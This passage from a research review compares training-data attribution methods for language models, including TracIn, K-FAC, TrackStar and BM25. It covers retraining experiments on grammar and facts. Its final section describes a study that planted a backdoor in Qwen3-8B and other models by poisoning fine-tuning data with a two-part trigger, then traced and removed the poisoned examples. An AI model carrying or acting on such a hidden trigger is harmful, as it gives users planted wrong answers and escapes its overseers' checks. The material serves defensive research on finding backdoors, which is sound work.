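apart from ties and sampling error. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore requires a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5, which is far from negligible. The average correlation can be close to zero while the average accuracy is high only if some test texts have positive correlations and others negative ones, so that they cancel out.

The Hessian can produce this pattern. Suppose three training texts have the gradients (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the inverse Hessian multiplies the second coordinate by 4. For a test gradient of (2, 1), the dot products are 3, 6 and 9 and the adjusted scores are 6, 12 and 18, so both rank the texts in the same order. For a test gradient of (2, −1), the dot products are 1, 2 and 3, but the adjusted scores are −2, −4 and −6, so the order reverses. The average correlation over the two test texts is zero, although the regression predicts every pair correctly for both.

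This interpretation follows from the design of the test, and it makes the high accuracy less useful than it seems. The regression reverses the plain score's ranking for the right test texts only because it was fitted to the Hessian-adjusted ranking. Someone who uses the plain score in place of the adjusted one does not have that ranking, and so does not know which test texts need the reversal.

Schoenegger and Roth also propose that agreement on pairs explains why earlier studies found different kinds of method similarly useful. Their figures give this little support. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within a group of methods. Between groups, only pairings of word overlap with embeddings passed 0.65, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.3 in either direction. Agreement was sometimes weak even within a group. For example, the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients predicted each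 other's pairs on the general instructions with an accuracy of 0.56.

### Training with and without a grammatical property

Also in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test attribution methods. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any of the sentences they had identified as having a certain grammatical property. If a model could no longer handle the property, the removed sentences had presumably taught the original model to do so. They then checked whether attribution methods could find those sentences in the full training set.

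Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The attribution test used only the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed. Each training sentence's score was its similarity to, or estimated influence on, the correct sentence minus the same measure for the incorrect one. This subtraction cancels much of the effect of what the two test sentences have in common, such as their topic.

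They compared BM25 with three gradient methods:

- GradSim is the cosine between the training and test gradients, with no correction for curvature.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from the average products of gradient entries over the training and test sentences. It uses this estimate to shrink directions in which gradients are usually large, especially those typical of the test sentences, before taking the cosine.
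- K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian described earlier, also ends with a cosine here.

The table gives results for the largest models. Five million sampled training sentences were ranked, and the last three columns show the average share of the top ten that had the property.

| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
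|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are" with a quantifier ("few") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best for all four properties, which supports using curvature in language models too. But TrackStar, which also uses a kind of curvature estimate, did worse than GradSim on wh-islands. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

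BM25 found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time, matched the best gradient method on wh-islands, and did worse on the other two properties. The perfect score is little evidence that BM25 measures influence. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so the difference between their BM25 scores depends only on that word. The experimenters had also used a list of such words to decide which sentences to remove, so BM25 was selecting sentences by the same criterion. Matching the differing word fails for "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", because they differ only in "not", and a search for "not" returns all kinds of negated sentences.

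Sentences without the property may also have helped to teach it. Many of K-FAC's apparent misses were related to the test pair. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" also links a male noun to a male pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by William Dai and colleagues that tested the effect of removing such indirect evidence. For 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential sentences that a filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. A low score in the table may therefore be partly due to defining a correct result too narrowly.

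### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

The definition of a correct result matters even more for facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tried to find which training examples had taught a model a fact. They looked for facts that a pretrained model did not seem to know, fine-tuned it on sentences that expressed them, and counted those sentences as the correct sources. They compared TracIn (with cosines in place of dot products), similarity between the model's hidden states, and BM25. On real facts, BM25 found the sources more precisely than either of the other two, even though it does not use the model.

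This was a fairer test of finding sentences that state a fact than of finding sentences that changed the model, for two reasons. The model may have nearly known some of the facts before fine-tuning, so the new sentences would have changed it little. Akyürek and colleagues, who point out both problems, call this one saturation, and a method that measures influence should then give those sentences low scores. A model can also infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, but the annotations mostly miss such indirect sources.

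They therefore built a second dataset of invented facts about 5,000 numbered entities, each with four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". No model could have learned these facts beforehand, and the varied names reduced the overlap in wording. The model-based methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this dataset.

BM25 would return the same sentences for a model that had never trained on them. Its success on real facts therefore shows that the training data states those facts, but not that these statements caused the model's answers.

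The filtering experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues shows how much similarity and influence can differ. They trained a model on English Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the correct answer first for all three wordings of the question. The model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities of a learned fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. A new model trained on the remaining text still answered 398 of the 659 (60%) correctly.

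Some of the 398 may be due to names that the filter missed, or to a model picking a likely answer without knowing the fact. Both models chose from a fixed list of candidates, and the filtered model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Still, for most of the learned facts, the model could answer correctly without training on the sentences most likely to state the fact. The leave-one-out influence of any single sentence would probably be even smaller.

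For the 261 facts that the new model lost, at most 26% of the top ten sentences selected by attribution methods mentioned both entities. For a model trained on a different corpus, the figure was at most 35%. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Of the top ten sentences that K-FAC selected from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities.

These sentences counted as misses, but many may have been among those removed before the fact was lost. They could have taught the model something useful, such as that a certain city is a common answer. Others look like side effects of the scoring. About a fifth of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short text.

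BM25 did worse than the gradient methods on these facts, the opposite of the earlier result on real facts. Much of the gap comes from subtracting the score for a wrong answer. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 is searching for "France" alone. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct answer only, which is closer to ordinary use. The paper also cites Tyler Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar and found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that entail a fact.

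The better method depends on why someone is searching. A reader who wants to check a chatbot's claim needs a passage that states it, and a search engine is a sensible way to find one. A developer who wants the model to stop making the claim needs to know which texts to remove, and removing only the passages that state it most clearly may not be enough.

### A trigger that works in only one context

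Li and colleagues tested this second use with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, the prompt contained both a "Review Set" label and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of note but a "Practice Set" label and a correct answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note, and their answers were correct. The model learned the rule well. It gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of test questions with both the note and the "Review Set" label, and about 94% of its answers were correct when either was missing.

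A good attribution method should find the 500 poisoned examples without flagging the 500 harmless ones that contain the same note. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the poisoned examples, with standard deviations over three training runs. Li and colleagues repeated the test on two other models.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
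| Random order | 0.105 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.006 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.492 ± 0.283 | 0.258 ± 0.235 | 0.626 ± 0.243 |
| Gradient dot product, answer logit | 0.221 ± 0.027 | 0.260 ± 0.039 | 0.448 ± 0.075 |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 ± 0.223 | 0.246 ± 0.110 | 0.115 ± 0.006 |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 ± 0.028 | 0.855 ± 0.059 | 0.464 ± 0.029 |

On Qwen3-8B, similarity did far better than chance, but it ranked 21% of the harmless trigger examples in the top tenth, about twice the share expected from a random order. These examples resemble the test prompts because they contain the same note. TracIn with the logit of the planted answer ranked only 0.1% of them in the top tenth, because it takes into account that they train the model towards correct answers.

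In a further check, Li and colleagues kept the test prompts the same but asked which training examples supported the correct answer instead of the planted one. TracIn's score for finding the poisoned examples fell from 0.872 to 0.061, as it should, because those examples work against the correct answer. Similarity's score stayed at exactly 0.492, because it ranks the same training examples first whichever answer is being explained.

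TracIn also depends on choosing the right behaviour to explain. It did no better than similarity when the loss was averaged over the whole response, most of which is an explanation that the poisoning left unchanged. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a similar finding by Matthew Kowal and colleagues (2026), in which influence on the ordinary loss picked out examples related to generic concepts in the prompt, while influence on a measure of the specific concept found the relevant trait more directly.

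Li and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B after removing the top 500 examples from each list. The examples chosen by TracIn with the answer logit were 84% poisoned, and removing them cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to 5%. Removing all 500 poisoned examples had the same effect. Removing the examples on the similarity list cut the success rate to 57% on average, with a standard deviation of 41 points. This spread is consistent with the backdoor disappearing in one of the three runs and surviving intact in the other two.

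On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity averaged 0.626, against 0.464 for TracIn, but this lead is uncertain because there were only three runs and their scores varied widely. Both methods flagged harmless trigger examples more often than chance. Llama had also learned the backdoor less well, giving the planted answer only 49% of the time. The two markers in the poisoned texts make them equally easy to recognise however little the model has learned from them, so a weak backdoor may hurt similarity less than it hurts a gradient-based method. Li and colleagues did not retrain Llama without the selected examples, so the results show which method found more of the planted texts, but not which method's selections would have done more to remove the backdoor.
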